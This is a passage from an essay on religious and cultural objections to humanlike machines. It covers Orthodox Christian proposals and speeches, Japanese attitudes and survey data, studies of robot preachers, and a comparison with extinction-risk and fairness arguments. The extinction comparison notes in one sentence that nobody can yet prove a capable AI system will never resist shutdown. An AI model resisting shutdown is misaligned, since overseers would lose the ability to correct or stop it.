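Most of these arguments set conditions on humanlike machines. Tech Policy Press' *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* describes its proposals as a way to engage with global AI development on clearer terms rather than a rejection of it. Akpah, writing from a seminary in Sierra Leone, likewise wants ubuntu to guide AI governance in *Ubuntu in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance*. Such conditions are to be expected from a moral outlook based on relationships, because the same talking robot may bring people together in a clinic and isolate a man in his flat.

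Relational thought does support an act-based objection to companion machines whose users aren't told what they are talking to, like the program that lets a lonely man believe a woman is writing to him. On Metz's account, two parties can't share a life if the terms are hidden from one of them. A program that he knows is a machine may still be a poor substitute for company, but it doesn't wrong him in this way. An objection to every humanoid needs a further premise, such as that the human form is too sacred for any machine. African and Māori carvers have long given human form to wood, which counts against that premise.

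Someone also has to judge whether a machine meets the conditions. Suppose a village council decides that a talking care robot would weaken family ties, but an old woman who has outlived her children wants one anyway. A strict reading of Menkiti gives her little ground to resist, since the community defines what she is. Gyekye would let her question the community's judgement and even reject it.

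## The Eastern Orthodox objection to giving machines a human image

Orthodox Christians venerate painted human images in their churches, but a Russian Orthodox priest, Fyodor Lukyanov, has proposed one of the broadest legal bans on humanlike machines. Lukyanov chairs the Moscow Patriarchate's commission on the family, motherhood and childhood. In April 2023 he told a round table at the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, that Russia should ban the "anthropomorphisation of programs".

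### What Lukyanov proposed

Dushakova and Dushakova (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Russian Orthodox Communities*, quote Lukyanov's proposal from the newspaper Vedomosti of 26 April 2023. A bracketed note, which may be Lukyanov's own or the reporters', defines anthropomorphisation as transferring the human image and its properties to inanimate objects. Lukyanov also asked for a law requiring neural networks to tell people that they are communicating with AI. In *Orthodox Attitude Toward AI*, a survey of church opinion published by OrthoChristian in December 2025, the priest Tarasiy Borozenets adds that Lukyanov wanted to keep children from using AI too early.

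News reports summarised the ban as one on robots with a human face and voice. The quoted wording does not mention faces, voices or names, but "properties" could include all three, and perhaps a sense of humour or the habit of saying "I". Read literally, the ban would require Yandex to redesign its voice assistant Alisa, which has a woman's name and voice. The explanation also covers shop mannequins, since they are inanimate objects with a human image, so it is broader than Lukyanov can have intended.

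Many social media posts presented the ban as a demand by the Russian Church. Dushakova and Dushakova note that it was one proposal in a priest's paper at an academic event, not an official statement. The Church cannot introduce bills in the Russian parliament, though it can lobby members. According to OrthoChristian's *AI employees seek protection for exposing risks* (2024), the lawyer Pavel Katkov thought the ban was technically feasible but expected it to reduce Russia's advantage in information technology.

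Borozenets still listed the ban as a proposal more than two years later. Meanwhile, Suragina, Mimoglyadova and other specialists from Russian technology companies and universities had taken a different approach. Their April 2024 *Рекомендации по цифровым имитациям* ("Recommendations on digital imitations") offered ethical guidance on creating and using imitations of living, dead and non-existent people. They may not have had Lukyanov in mind, but they evidently expected such imitations to remain legal.

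### A face with nobody behind it

Lukyanov's reported words contain little theology, but other Orthodox writers explain the theological basis for the objection. In Genesis, God makes human beings in his own image. John of Damascus, an eighth-century theologian, understood this image as mind and free will. Borozenets likewise writes that consciousness, will and moral choice belong only to human beings, because God made them in his image. Ladas (2025), in *Orthodox Christian Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI simulates human behaviour but lacks personhood, freedom and spiritual discernment. People take a face and a voice as signs that they are with someone who could love them, refuse them or answer to God. Anyone who gives a machine a human face therefore claims for it a likeness it does not have.

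This argument has a gap. If the divine image consists in mind and free will, it is not in the face. A bank that says its faceless program "decided" to refuse a loan therefore attributes more of that image to the program than a manufacturer attributes to a cleaning robot by painting eyes on it.

One Orthodox argument is that face and person belong together. The Greek word *prosopon* means both, and Christians believe that God took a human face in Christ. Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a wider shift in Christian theology. Older readings placed the image of God in a capacity such as reason, while newer ones place it in the task of ruling the world or in relationships. The relational reading suits the objection best, because it would still apply if machines reasoned better than people.

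Dushakova and Dushakova quote a church spokesman, Vakhtang Kipshidze, who draws on the relational idea when he says that people find joy and strength in one another's company because God made them in his image. Michael, Michael and Bookman quote a simpler remark by the English Orthodox bishop Kallistos Ware, that you may love your computer but it does not love you.

### Why icons are different

Several Byzantine emperors tried to abolish icons in the eighth and ninth centuries, and their opponents had to explain why a picture of Christ was not an idol. A council at Nicaea in 787 ruled that Christians may venerate icons but must worship only God, and that the honour they show an icon passes to the person it depicts. The monk Theodore the Studite added that an icon depicts a particular person, not human nature in general. Painters therefore write the saint's name on the icon.

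A woman who kisses an icon of Saint Nicholas means to honour Nicholas himself. A humanoid receptionist with an invented name and face depicts nobody, so if she confides in it, she is trusting only the machine. She can therefore kiss the icon and refuse to confide in the receptionist without contradicting herself.

Pavel Florensky, a Russian priest and engineer whom the Soviet secret police shot in 1937, came close to describing this problem in his book *Iconostasis*. He contrasted the holy countenance in an icon with a mask, which passes for a face but is empty inside. Florensky was writing about people whom sin had hollowed out, but his description arguably fits an android better.

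The argument does not cover every humanoid. An android of Saint Nicholas would depict a particular person, as an icon does, so a critic would have to object to the words its makers gave it, as some Hindus did with videos of Krishna. The argument also differs from that of most Muslim jurists, who object to making any figure of a living creature. Orthodox Christians accept such figures, so they can object only to what the machine is presented as.

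### Statues and dolls

If it is wrong to make a human form with no person behind it, then it is also wrong to make many statues and dolls, which depict nobody in particular. Orthodox Christians have mostly preferred flat icons to statues in church, but churches in the Perm region, near the Urals, had carved wooden figures of a seated Christ. Toymakers have worked for centuries in Sergiyev Posad, the town around one of Russia's most important monasteries. Local tradition holds that the monastery's founder, Saint Sergius, carved wooden toys for children.

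This reply defeats the objection to human form as such. A defender of the ban can still argue that a chatbot answers the person talking to it, whereas a girl talking to her doll has to supply both sides of the conversation. But then the problem is the conversation, and a text-only companion program is worse than a silent humanoid that stacks shelves, even though a law against human faces would ban only the humanoid.

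The reply also makes Lukyanov's proposed notice look more useful than his ban. If the wrong is deception, telling users that they are talking to AI largely removes it, even if the program keeps its human face. A defender of the ban could answer that a lonely man may read the notice every morning and still feel that the face on his screen is glad to see him. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about how people react, which researchers could test by giving some users a companion with a face and others the same program without one.

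### From a neutral tool to the age of Antichrist

The Russian Church has no binding document on AI, and Borozenets reports that no single text or church council has settled its attitude. He relies on a general statement of social teaching from 2000 that requires technology to serve people and respect their freedom and dignity. Archpriest Alexander Abramov, the secretary of the Church's bioethics commission, notes that the early church fathers left no direct guidance on technology. Borozenets says that the Church's various approaches complement one another, but they differ more than that suggests.

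Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Church, worries most about people's ties to one another. He explained why in a speech to the Supreme Church Council on 25 June 2025, which Orthodoxia News Agency published. He said that many people already choose to communicate with a machine, and conceded that this can be faster and sometimes richer in content than talking to a person. But he argued that society depends on bonds between people, and that those who can no longer communicate with each other lose the ability to love, forgive and feel compassion, and then the ability to tell good from evil. Kirill identified this last loss with the age of Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christians expect before the end of the world, because people would then accept a villain as a great leader.

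The later steps of Kirill's argument are hard to accept, because Orthodox Christians revere hermits who hardly spoke to anyone for decades and do not think those hermits forgot the difference between good and evil. Kirill could reply that a hermit gives up company for prayer, not for an imitation of company. Even so, his objection is about outcomes and applies to a plain text chatbot as much as to an android. In the same speech, he denied that the Church had ever rejected scientific progress as such.

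Kirill spoke again about the end times in November 2026, at a meeting of the World Russian People's Council, a church-linked public body. Kommersant's *Патриарх Кирилл связал приближение апокалипсиса с развитием ИИ* ("Patriarch Kirill linked the approach of the apocalypse to the development of AI", 2026) reports that he called AI more powerful than nuclear energy and said its development made the prophecies of the apocalypse seem ever closer. But he also told Christians not to despair, according to Meduza's *Russian Orthodox Patriarch Kirill says God will task Christians with taming AI* (2026). He thinks people still have two advantages over AI, will and morality, and that only faith in God gives them a chance of controlling it. He said Russia had a special mission in this, and others in the Council had already called for an "Orthodox" AI, as UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Orthodox Church Calls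 for Creation of "Spiritual" AI* reports.

His claim about faith is too strong. An atheist engineer who gives up her job rather than release a dangerous system shows both will and morality.

Metropolitan Clement of Kaluga heads a church commission that studies AI. Borozenets reports that he considers it categorically unacceptable to declare AI a moral subject or a person. In a 2023 newspaper column that Dushakova and Dushakova describe, Clement wrote that Christians come to know God through other people and serve Christ by helping them. He feared that people would get used to talking to an artificial substitute and giving it their attention.

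This complaint differs from Kirill's because it concerns what people owe to others. A man who spends an evening consoling a chatbot that says it is sad has helped nobody, when he could have visited a neighbour in hospital. The chatbot's human manner matters here because few people would try to console software without one. Clement does not conclude that Russia should stop developing AI. OrthoChristian reports that in March 2024 he said the Church could not prohibit it but could "raise its voice".

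Vladimir Legoyda, who runs the Patriarchate's department for relations with society and the media, regards AI as a neutral tool. He said at a forum in November 2023 that everything depends on how people use a scientific product. The late Dimitry Smirnov, Lukyanov's predecessor as head of the family commission, similarly compared AI to a knife.

Legoyda makes an exception for the sacraments. In a 2026 interview with the news agency TASS, published in English by OrthoChristian as *There Are Areas Where Artificial Intelligence Should Not Be Allowed*, he accepts AI for educational videos and for finding sermon material, but calls confession to an electronic assistant completely unacceptable. He probably rules out this use, even if the tool is neutral, because Orthodox confession requires an ordained priest, so a program cannot hear a confession at all.

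Ordinary believers seem closer to Legoyda than to Lukyanov. Dushakova and Dushakova collected 3,043 media messages from 2023 that mentioned both religion and AI. They found much discussion of dangers and limits, but little doubt about practical uses. Believers' objections mostly concerned religious meaning. Valaam Monastery received many likes when it posted nine AI-generated pictures of itself, while one commenter elsewhere thought it dangerous that an Orthodox blogger had asked a program to draw Christ. The researchers could not always tell whether an account belonged to a church member. Opinions may also have changed since 2023, which was ChatGPT's first full year.

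### Constantinople

Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew, the archbishop of Constantinople, ranks first in honour among Orthodox bishops. He has no authority over the Russian Church, which broke off communion with him in 2018. In 2016 he presided over a council of Orthodox churches in Crete, which the Russian Church did not attend. The bishops welcomed the benefits of technology but warned against manipulating human freedom and using people as mere means. They also said that scientific knowledge does not by itself move people to act morally. This position clearly counts against AI that manipulates its users, but it gives no particular reason to ban human faces on machines.

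Archbishop Elpidophoros, who leads Bartholomew's church in America, said in September 2026 that AI can put together the words of a prayer but cannot pray, according to the Greek news site Cretalive (2026). On this view, a person might still read out a prayer that a program wrote, as she would read one from a book, because she would be the one praying.

### Artificial priests

Church officials have been firmer about imitation priests than about human faces in general. In March 2026 the Belarusian branch of the Russian Church warned against virtual "clergymen" whose words may bear little resemblance to Christian teaching, according to OrthoChristian's *Belarusian Church warns of AI-generated spiritual fakes* (2026). The Kazakh branch went further on 5 May in the Orthodox Church of Kazakhstan's *Statement of the Department for Public Relations* (2026). Its officials called AI a tool that nobody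 can judge good or evil apart from its use, but they declared three things unacceptable:

- artificially generated images of clergymen
- preaching or spiritual guidance in the Church's name without a real priest behind it
- anonymous or pseudo-realistic religious content that misleads believers

They reasoned that a priest's image can't be separated from his ordination, from apostolic succession (the line of ordinations the Church traces back to the apostles) or from his personal responsibility before God. They also mentioned fraudsters who collect money by pretending it is for charity.

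The argument from responsibility is strong for spiritual guidance, because no bishop can discipline an artificial priest that tells a woman to go back to a violent husband. The argument is weaker for images alone, since actors play priests in films without being ordained, and viewers understand that they are acting. In his TASS interview, Legoyda was amused by a clip of a generated priest joking about funeral hymns. A strict reading of the Kazakh statement would make that clip unacceptable.

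Other Orthodox institutions have made their own chatbots. Bogdanovski reports in *AI Jesus?* that the Metropolis of Nea Ionia in Athens has released and fully endorsed a chatbot called LOGOS. Tuman, a fourteenth-century monastery in eastern Serbia, launched Tumanko, which appears as a priest-like figure with a black robe and a smartphone. It drew more than 800,000 interactions in the first 24 hours, and the servers crashed. Tumanko only gives information about the church and its history, but the Kazakh officials' objection would apply to its robe if the figure counts as a clergyman.

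## Do attitudes to humanlike machines really divide East from West?

The teachers and jurists discussed so far do not fit the religious explanation that many writers give for why Japan seems so fond of robots. These writers usually say that Shinto and Buddhism have left East Asians at ease with machines that look and act like people, while Judaism, Christianity and Islam have taught their followers to fear them. Confucius, however, cursed the inventor of humanlike tomb figures, and five of the seven scholars who wrote about the imitation of living beings for the Doha session would allow at least some humanoids. Ordinary people may disagree with their teachers, and psychologists have surveyed them, mostly by comparing Japan with the United States.

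### The animism thesis

Shinto, the oldest religion of Japan, grew out of animism, the belief that spirits can inhabit objects. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) explain in *Does Japan really have robot mania?* that if a stone or a tree can have a spirit, a robot might have one too. They quote the Japanese robotics pioneer Makoto Nishimura, who wrote in 1928 that if humans are the children of nature, artificial humans are "nature's grandchildren". But to a devout Jew, Christian or Muslim, someone who builds a humanlike machine may seem to usurp God's role. They also report that an Arab journalist once called the creation of robots a "God-crushing act".

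Naho Kitano, a Japanese researcher, connected her country's attitude to robots with an old belief that tools can have spirits. Other versions of the thesis rely less on spirits. Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, credit Geraci with the point that Shinto treats people as part of nature and not as its governors. The engineer Frédéric Kaplan thought Westerners explain themselves through machines, as when they compared the heart to a pump, and then feel diminished when a machine does something only people could do before. According to Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Kaplan believed that Japanese culture separates the natural from the artificial less strictly, so building a humanlike machine is a good way to learn about human nature.

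These explanations are less consistent than they seem. An animist may welcome a robot because they believe it has a spirit, whereas a Buddhist may think neither the robot nor its owner has a soul. People who believe an object has a spirit may also disapprove of what others do with it. For example, Hindus who believe a god is present in a consecrated image may still object to a chatbot that speaks as Krishna.

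It is also unclear who holds the animist belief. MacDorman and colleagues report that Japanese robotics researchers often mentioned Shinto animism as a reason for their country's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing in it. The researchers' own view of robot consciousness was closer to functionalism, the theory that anything that functions as a mind is a mind. Animism could still shape the habits of people who no longer believe in it, as religion has shaped many customs. But this makes the thesis harder to test, because a Japanese engineer who denies having any animist beliefs no longer counts against it.

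### State and industry

Other scholars think Japan's fondness for robots owes more to officials and companies than to Shinto. Innovation 25, a plan the Japanese government published in 2007, described an imaginary family in 2025 that shared its home with a robot. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, who has studied the plan, argues that officials promoted such robots as a way to look after old people and help women combine work with children, without admitting large numbers of foreign carers. Ikari and colleagues report that Selma Šabanović, who studies social robots, has similarly argued that Japan's identity as a "robot nation" may result from deliberate policy and publicity.

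Economic history supports this account. MacDorman and colleagues note that by 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States. Japanese companies usually retrained workers whose jobs robots had taken, while American companies more often dismissed them. Japanese car workers therefore had less reason than American car workers to fear robots, regardless of their beliefs about spirits. Chinese companies now make most of the world's humanoid robots, though China has no Shinto tradition.

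Japan's *karakuri*, clockwork dolls that served tea and shot arrows, show that the Japanese enjoyed humanlike machines centuries before any government had a robot policy. Defenders of the animism thesis can cite them, but the dolls don't show that the Japanese enjoyed such machines more than other people did, since European and Muslim craftsmen built similar figures.

The two explanations are compatible, since a government may find robots easier to promote where people already like the idea, but they lead to different predictions. If policy and publicity are responsible, attitudes should change when the publicity changes, and devout Japanese people should be no fonder of robots than less devout ones. If animism is responsible, people with animist habits should be fonder of robots than others in the same country.

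### Japanese respondents and the stereotype

Early surveys gave little support to the idea that the Japanese love robots. Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005), in *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, compared Japanese, Chinese and Dutch respondents and found the Japanese significantly more concerned about robots' impact on society. They suggested that people who see robots more often also know more about their shortcomings.

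In the larger survey of 2007, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues asked 467 people from seven countries to rate 14 statements about robots from 1 to 5, scored so that higher numbers meant more negative attitudes. On the questions about interacting with robots, Americans averaged 1.49 and Japanese respondents 1.75, a difference that could be due to chance. German and Chinese respondents were significantly more negative, at 2.10 and 2.17, and did not differ significantly from each other. These results group Japan with the United States and Britain, and China with Germany, rather than dividing East from West. Mexicans were the most negative, but only 21 took part.

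Bartneck and colleagues again concluded that the Japanese were concerned about the social impact of robots, but their figures support this only weakly. On the social questions, the Japanese were less negative on average than the Chinese, Germans, British and Mexicans. They had the highest average on the questions about robots and emotion, but only the difference from Germany was statistically significant.

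Recruitment also affected the comparison. About half of the respondents came from online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and these fans were more positive about robots than other people. They made up 60 per cent of the Japanese respondents but 38 per cent of the Germans. Differences between the national averages therefore partly reflect the share of Aibo fans in each sample.

MacDorman and colleagues avoided this problem by inviting random samples of academic staff at Indiana University and Osaka University, though not everyone they invited took part. They analysed answers from 479 people in the United States and 237 in Japan. Since 95 per cent of the Japanese participants were men, the fairest comparison is between men. Both groups of men preferred people to robots, but the Americans' preference was slightly stronger, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. The Japanese men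 also felt a little warmer towards robots, by 0.42 points on an eleven-point scale.

People may give the answer they think their country or profession expects, so the researchers also used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories. Someone who associates robots with unpleasant things should sort faster when "robot" and "unpleasant" share a key than when "robot" and "pleasant" do. Both nationalities associated pleasant words more strongly with humans than with robots, and the two groups did not differ significantly. In a second test with pictures of weapons, both groups associated weapons more with robots than with humans, the Americans somewhat more strongly.

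The implicit results make it less likely that the Japanese participants had a strong affection for robots that their polite answers concealed. They don't show what people secretly believe, however, because a person can pick up an association from films without agreeing with it. The samples also consisted of academics, and Osaka University builds androids, so the Japanese staff had seen far more of robots than most people. If anything, that would probably make them more enthusiastic than other Japanese people.

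### Machines that look almost human

Questions about robots in general may not reveal attitudes to humanlike ones, because a person can like robot dogs and still dislike a robot that looks like a woman. Bartneck (2008), in *Who like androids more*, showed 18 pictures of faces to 54 Americans and 58 Japanese people at universities. The pictures included toy robots, mechanical-looking humanoids, realistic androids and real women, but he told participants that all of them were robots. The Japanese participants liked a face less the more human it looked. They liked the toys and humanoids more than the Americans did, but they liked the androids less.

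Fourteen years later, Castelo and Sarvary (2022) found almost the reverse in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*. In their first study, 250 Americans and 143 Japanese people each saw one of three home robots and reported how creeped out, uneasy or unnerved they would feel with it, which was converted to a comfort score from 0 to 10. Americans were more comfortable than the Japanese with the two simpler robots. With Nadine, an android with skin and hair, American comfort fell from about 7.2 to 4.9, while Japanese comfort fell from about 6.2 to 5.5, a drop that could have been due to chance.

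Their second study, with 200 American and 193 Japanese participants, included a photograph of the woman Nadine was modelled on. Some participants read that she was human, and others that she was a robot.

| What participants saw | American comfort | Japanese comfort |
|---|---|---|
| The woman, labelled as human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| Kuri, a simple home robot | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| The same woman, labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
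| Nadine, the android | 3.34 | 5.19 |

Calling the woman a robot lowered comfort by 3.7 points among Americans and 1.7 among the Japanese. Clumsy design cannot explain this, since the face was perfect and did not change with the label. People in both countries evidently mind what the thing is as well as how it looks, as someone who objects to simulated presence would expect. But a participant might feel uneasy because she fears a trick or has never met such a robot, without judging it morally wrong to build one.

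Castelo and Sarvary suggest that Japanese participants were less troubled because they saw robots as more alive. On a five-point scale, Japanese participants rated the robots 2.56 for liveliness and Americans rated them 2.23, and people who gave higher ratings were more comfortable. This is some evidence for the animism thesis, though the difference is only a third of a point. People who already like a robot may also be more willing to call it lifelike, so comfort could be raising the ratings.

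These results are hard to reconcile with Bartneck's. He measured how much people liked a face, while Castelo and Sarvary asked how it would feel to deal with a robot made for the home. He also studied mainly young people at universities, at a time when androids were a novelty. Bartneck expected that a study ten years later would probably produce different results, because people might get used to androids. If he was right, a preference that changes within fourteen years is unlikely to come directly from a religion as old as Shinto.

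### Testing religion directly

Comparing countries cannot separate the effects of Shinto from those of Japanese television, employment or government policy. Ikari and colleagues therefore measured people's beliefs as well as their nationality. They surveyed 1,802 Americans and 1,979 Japanese people online. They showed participants pictures of three humanoid robots and described 13 cases in which someone mistreats a robot, such as firing a pellet gun at one in the woods. Participants rated how acceptable each act was.

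Japanese participants objected more strongly to the mistreatment, by 0.54 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a medium-sized difference. If the scores followed a normal curve, about 70 per cent of Japanese participants would score above the average American.

Religious belief explained very little of this. Americans with stronger supernatural beliefs cared slightly less about robots, while Japanese people with stronger supernatural beliefs cared slightly more. In both countries the effect was below a tenth of a standard deviation, after allowing for age, sex, education, empathy and experience with robots. The directions fit the thesis, but knowing only how devout someone was would hardly help predict their view of robots.

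Specific values mattered more. Americans who thought humans are the most important beings in the world cared less about mistreated robots (an effect of 0.22 standard deviations). Japanese people with animist habits, such as feeling that a handmade object contains part of its maker's soul, cared more (an effect of 0.19). Americans with animist habits cared slightly less. Ikari and colleagues suggest that Americans who draw a sharp line between people and machines may reject robots that seem to cross it, but they say this needs more study.

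The researchers found no significant difference between Japan and the United States in animist habits or in the tendency to see human qualities in things, which is a problem for the animism thesis. If the Japanese are no more animist than Americans, animism cannot explain the gap between them just by being more common in Japan. At most, it has a different effect on how people treat robots in each country, perhaps because Japanese stories have taught people there to count robots among the things that can have souls. However, the researchers left out questions about divinity in nature because these were too closely tied to Shinto. That made the comparison fairer, but it may also have removed the kind of animism in which the countries differ most.

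People who score high on this survey may want robots to be treated well but object to humanlike machines. They might think it cruel to shoot at a humanoid and still believe that nobody should have made it. Kim and Strudler's reason for respecting robots, that people make them in the human image, could also be a reason not to make them.

### Robot preachers

If East Asian religions make people comfortable with robots, that comfort should be visible in temples. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues studied how visitors reacted to machines that preach. They started from a theory that people learn religion from those who show their belief through sacrifices such as fasting or celibacy. A robot can recite a sermon, but it makes no such sacrifices.

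At Kodaiji in Kyoto, researchers surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard a sermon from either the android Mindar or a human priest. They paid each visitor 1,000 yen, about eight dollars, and invited them to give some of it to the temple. Of those who had heard the priest, 80 per cent gave something, compared with 68 per cent of those who had heard Mindar. Visitors rated human preachers as more credible, at 3.51 out of 5 against 3.12 for Mindar. The gap in giving was mainly among visitors who found human preachers especially credible, while those who found them less credible gave about as often after either sermon.

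The visitors had chosen which building to enter, so the two audiences differed from the start. Only 39 per cent of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62 per cent of the priest's. The sermons also differed. The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for religious beliefs and earlier gifts, but such adjustments cannot remove every difference between the audiences.

The team had more control at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where a robot preached on some days and a human on others, in random order. Both gave the same sermon from the *Daodejing*. Among 239 visitors, those who heard the robot donated less and were less willing to hand out leaflets for the temple. They rated the preacher 1.15 points less credible on a five-point scale, and the temple 0.80 points less. However, the researchers randomised days over only two weeks but treated each visitor as an independent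 case, so a few rainy days or a nearby festival could have affected many visitors in one group at once.

In a third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon online. Those who believed an AI program had written it expected to feel less committed to their faith after hearing it in church than those who believed a preacher had written it (5.41 versus 6.41 out of 10). They also thought the AI much less capable of thinking or feeling.

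Japanese temple visitors, Singaporean Taoists and American Christians all responded less well to the machine. The studies used different measures, so they can't show which group minded more, but they give no sign that Buddhism or Taoism removes the problem. They also suggest that people object because they think a preacher should believe the sermon, a view that people in many traditions could share.

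That reason was partly built into the questionnaire, because one of the credibility items was whether the preacher believed its own message. Visitors who answered no for a robot may only have been stating a fact. The donations are better evidence, but giving less is a mild reaction. Two-thirds of Mindar's audience still gave money to the temple, which few people would do if they thought the temple had committed sacrilege.

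### What a poll about AI can show

Opinion polls cover far more countries than these experiments do. In a 25-country survey published by the Pew Research Center in October 2025, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In South Korea the figure was 16 per cent. These national averages fit a division between East and West, but they can't show whether religion explains it. South Korea has millions of Christians and no Shinto tradition of its own. A pollster would have to compare Korean Christians with Korean Buddhists of similar age and income, and then make similar comparisons in other countries.

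Polls of this kind also group together people with very different worries. A translator who expects to lose her job and a man who believes God forbids human figures may both say they are concerned. A Muslim who accepts the Dar al-Mustafa fatwa could regard building a humanoid as a major sin but still be counted as an enthusiast because he is excited about AI that detects tumours.

The studies of robots are more specific, but they leave out most of the people whose objections this report covers. None of those described here sampled a Muslim-majority country, India or sub-Saharan Africa. Almost all their evidence for the second half of the thesis, that monotheists fear humanlike machines, therefore comes from samples in which the monotheists are mostly American Christians.

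The same question about religion can measure different things in different countries. Ikari and colleagues found that Americans with stronger supernatural beliefs tended to visit places of worship more often, with a correlation of 0.43, but in Japan the correlation was only 0.15. Many Japanese people visit shrines to see the sights or to pray for their families, and they may take part in both Shinto and Buddhist events without feeling loyal to either. Shrine visits are therefore a poor guide to who believes that a robot can have a spirit.

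Official teaching is an equally poor guide to what believers think. Russian believers mostly accepted practical uses of AI despite what Lukyanov proposed, and many Sikh families keep portraits of the Gurus although clergy have forbidden films about them. People can also be less receptive than their religious institutions. The temple at Kodaiji welcomed an android, but it seems to have moved some visitors less than a priest did.

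A better survey would ask whether it is wrong to make a machine that harms nobody and whose users know what it is. Researchers could change one feature at a time, as Castelo and Sarvary did with the label on the photograph. They might ask people in Jakarta about a cleaning robot with a complete body and then about the same robot without a head. They might ask people in Varanasi about a chatbot that explains Krishna's teaching and another that speaks as Krishna.

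The answers would matter more in some traditions than in others. If most Muslims in Jakarta saw nothing wrong with the complete robot, Kharif would not change her ruling, since it rests on hadiths. Menkiti thinks the community defines the person, so a follower of his would find it harder to ignore what most of the community thought.

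## How these objections differ from arguments about extinction and fairness

Suppose an 84-year-old widower receives a humanoid carer with a kind face and a patient voice. Years of testing have shown that it does not drop people or give them the wrong pills, and nobody can hack it. It understands every accent equally well, and the health service lends one to anyone who needs it. The man has a clear mind, knows that it is a machine, and likes it. His son used to visit every evening but now visits only on Sundays.

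Someone who worries about human extinction has little reason to object to this carer, unless the research behind it also helps people build more dangerous systems. Someone who worries about fairness has none if the company treated its workers and suppliers decently. Several religious objections still apply, and the table compares two of them with the extinction and fairness arguments.

| Question | Extinction-risk argument | Fairness argument | Islamic ban on figures | Confucian duty to parents |
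|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the act wrong? | Everyone alive, and future generations | The people who get worse treatment | God | The father |
| Where does the wrong lie? | In the risk of disaster | In unequal treatment or its results | In making the figure | In leaving him to the machine |
| Would a safe and fair machine remove it? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can benefits outweigh it? | Some people think so | Sometimes | No, but necessity may excuse it | No, but hardship may excuse it |
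| Whom does it bind? | Everyone who develops AI | Everyone who makes or uses AI | Muslims | Sons and daughters |

Muslims do not believe that anyone can harm God, but a person can wrong someone without harming them, as in Metz's case of the researchers who secretly monitor people. A jurist can likewise hold that the engineer wronged God by doing something only God has the right to do. The old man's happiness makes no difference to this objection because he is not the one wronged. It matters more to the Confucian objection, which holds that his son has let him down. But even if he told his son not to worry, the son may still be ashamed of having failed him.

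The two religious objections also blame different people. Under the Dar al-Mustafa fatwa, the engineer committed a major sin by building the carer, but the old man may keep it for housework. A Confucian would have little objection to an engineer building a machine to lift and wash people, but would ask why the son stopped visiting on weekdays.

Some fairness arguments don't depend on effects. A bank that refuses a woman a loan because of her caste wrongs her even if another bank offers her a better one the next morning. The extinction-risk argument depends on effects, but it can hold even if the disaster never happens, just as a driver who overtakes on a blind bend wrongs his passengers even if the road turns out to be empty. Engineers could in principle meet both the fairness and extinction objections by building a better machine.

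Some religious objectors may be easier to satisfy than people who fear extinction. Nobody knows how to prove that a very capable AI system will never resist shutdown, but a manufacturer can build a nursing robot without a head, and most Islamic jurists would then accept it. A redesign would not answer the objection that a son should care for his parents himself.

Act-based objections are not always absolute. Some of the Doha jurists would allow humanoids in medicine because necessity makes forbidden things permissible. This exception requires a need, and a benefit alone is not enough. A Muslim may eat pork to avoid starving, but not because he prefers it to lamb. On this reasoning, a company could build a humanlike carer if no plainer machine could lift an old man safely, but not because he likes its face. People who weigh extinction risk, by contrast, compare amounts, so they might accept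 a tiny risk for a cure for cancer but refuse a large one.

The extinction-risk argument can persuade anyone who wants humanity to survive, whereas the argument for banning figures can persuade only people who accept the hadiths. But religious leaders do not always limit their demands to their own followers. Lukyanov wanted a law that would bind Russian atheists too, and the Sikh order on portraying the Gurus applies to film-makers of any faith.

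### Harm that a safety test would miss

Some objections that seem to be about the act itself depend on the harm it may cause. The two strictest Doha papers rely partly on the principle of blocking the means to forbidden things. Al-Qarafi, the jurist who built the mechanical clock, gave examples of how far this principle goes. Jurists agree that nobody may dig a well in a public road, because someone will fall in. They also agree that people may grow grapes, although some of the grapes will become wine. They disagree about cases in between, such as sales on credit that may disguise a loan at interest.

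A jurist who forbids the carer because humanoids will confuse people about what a human being is must therefore think it is more like the well than the vineyard. The ruling covers a whole class of machines, so the fact that the old man is not confused does not refute it, just as one skilled driver on an empty road does not refute a speed limit. If thousands of families in Amman used such carers for ten years and nobody became confused, the argument from confusion would fail, and only the objection that making them imitates God's creation would remain.

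Hershock's objection about lost attention is also about outcomes, but the company's tests would not detect the harm he fears. A buyer who asks whether a machine is "safe" usually wants to know whether it injures people, but Hershock and Patriarch Kirill worry about what people become. An objection can therefore apply to a machine that passes every ordinary test and still depend on facts that researchers could investigate.

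The accountability objection need not apply to the carer at all, as long as a human being answers for its mistakes.

### The pope's encyclical

Western Christians have their own objections based on religion and dignity. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the pope signed this letter on AI on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the treatment of workers in the industrial age.

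Leo XIV starts from the belief that God created people in his own image. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that he also appeals to universal human rights, which lets him address non-Catholics. He grants that combining humans with technology may bring some advantages, but he is concerned about the vision behind transhumanism.

Leo also criticises the "technocratic paradigm", in which efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions. Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, quotes Leo's warning against equating a full life with "having more, reducing weakness, eliminating uncertainty and exerting total control". Risse reaches a similar view from secular political philosophy. He thinks the main problem is a system that subordinates people to data collection, rather than a few companies that misuse it.

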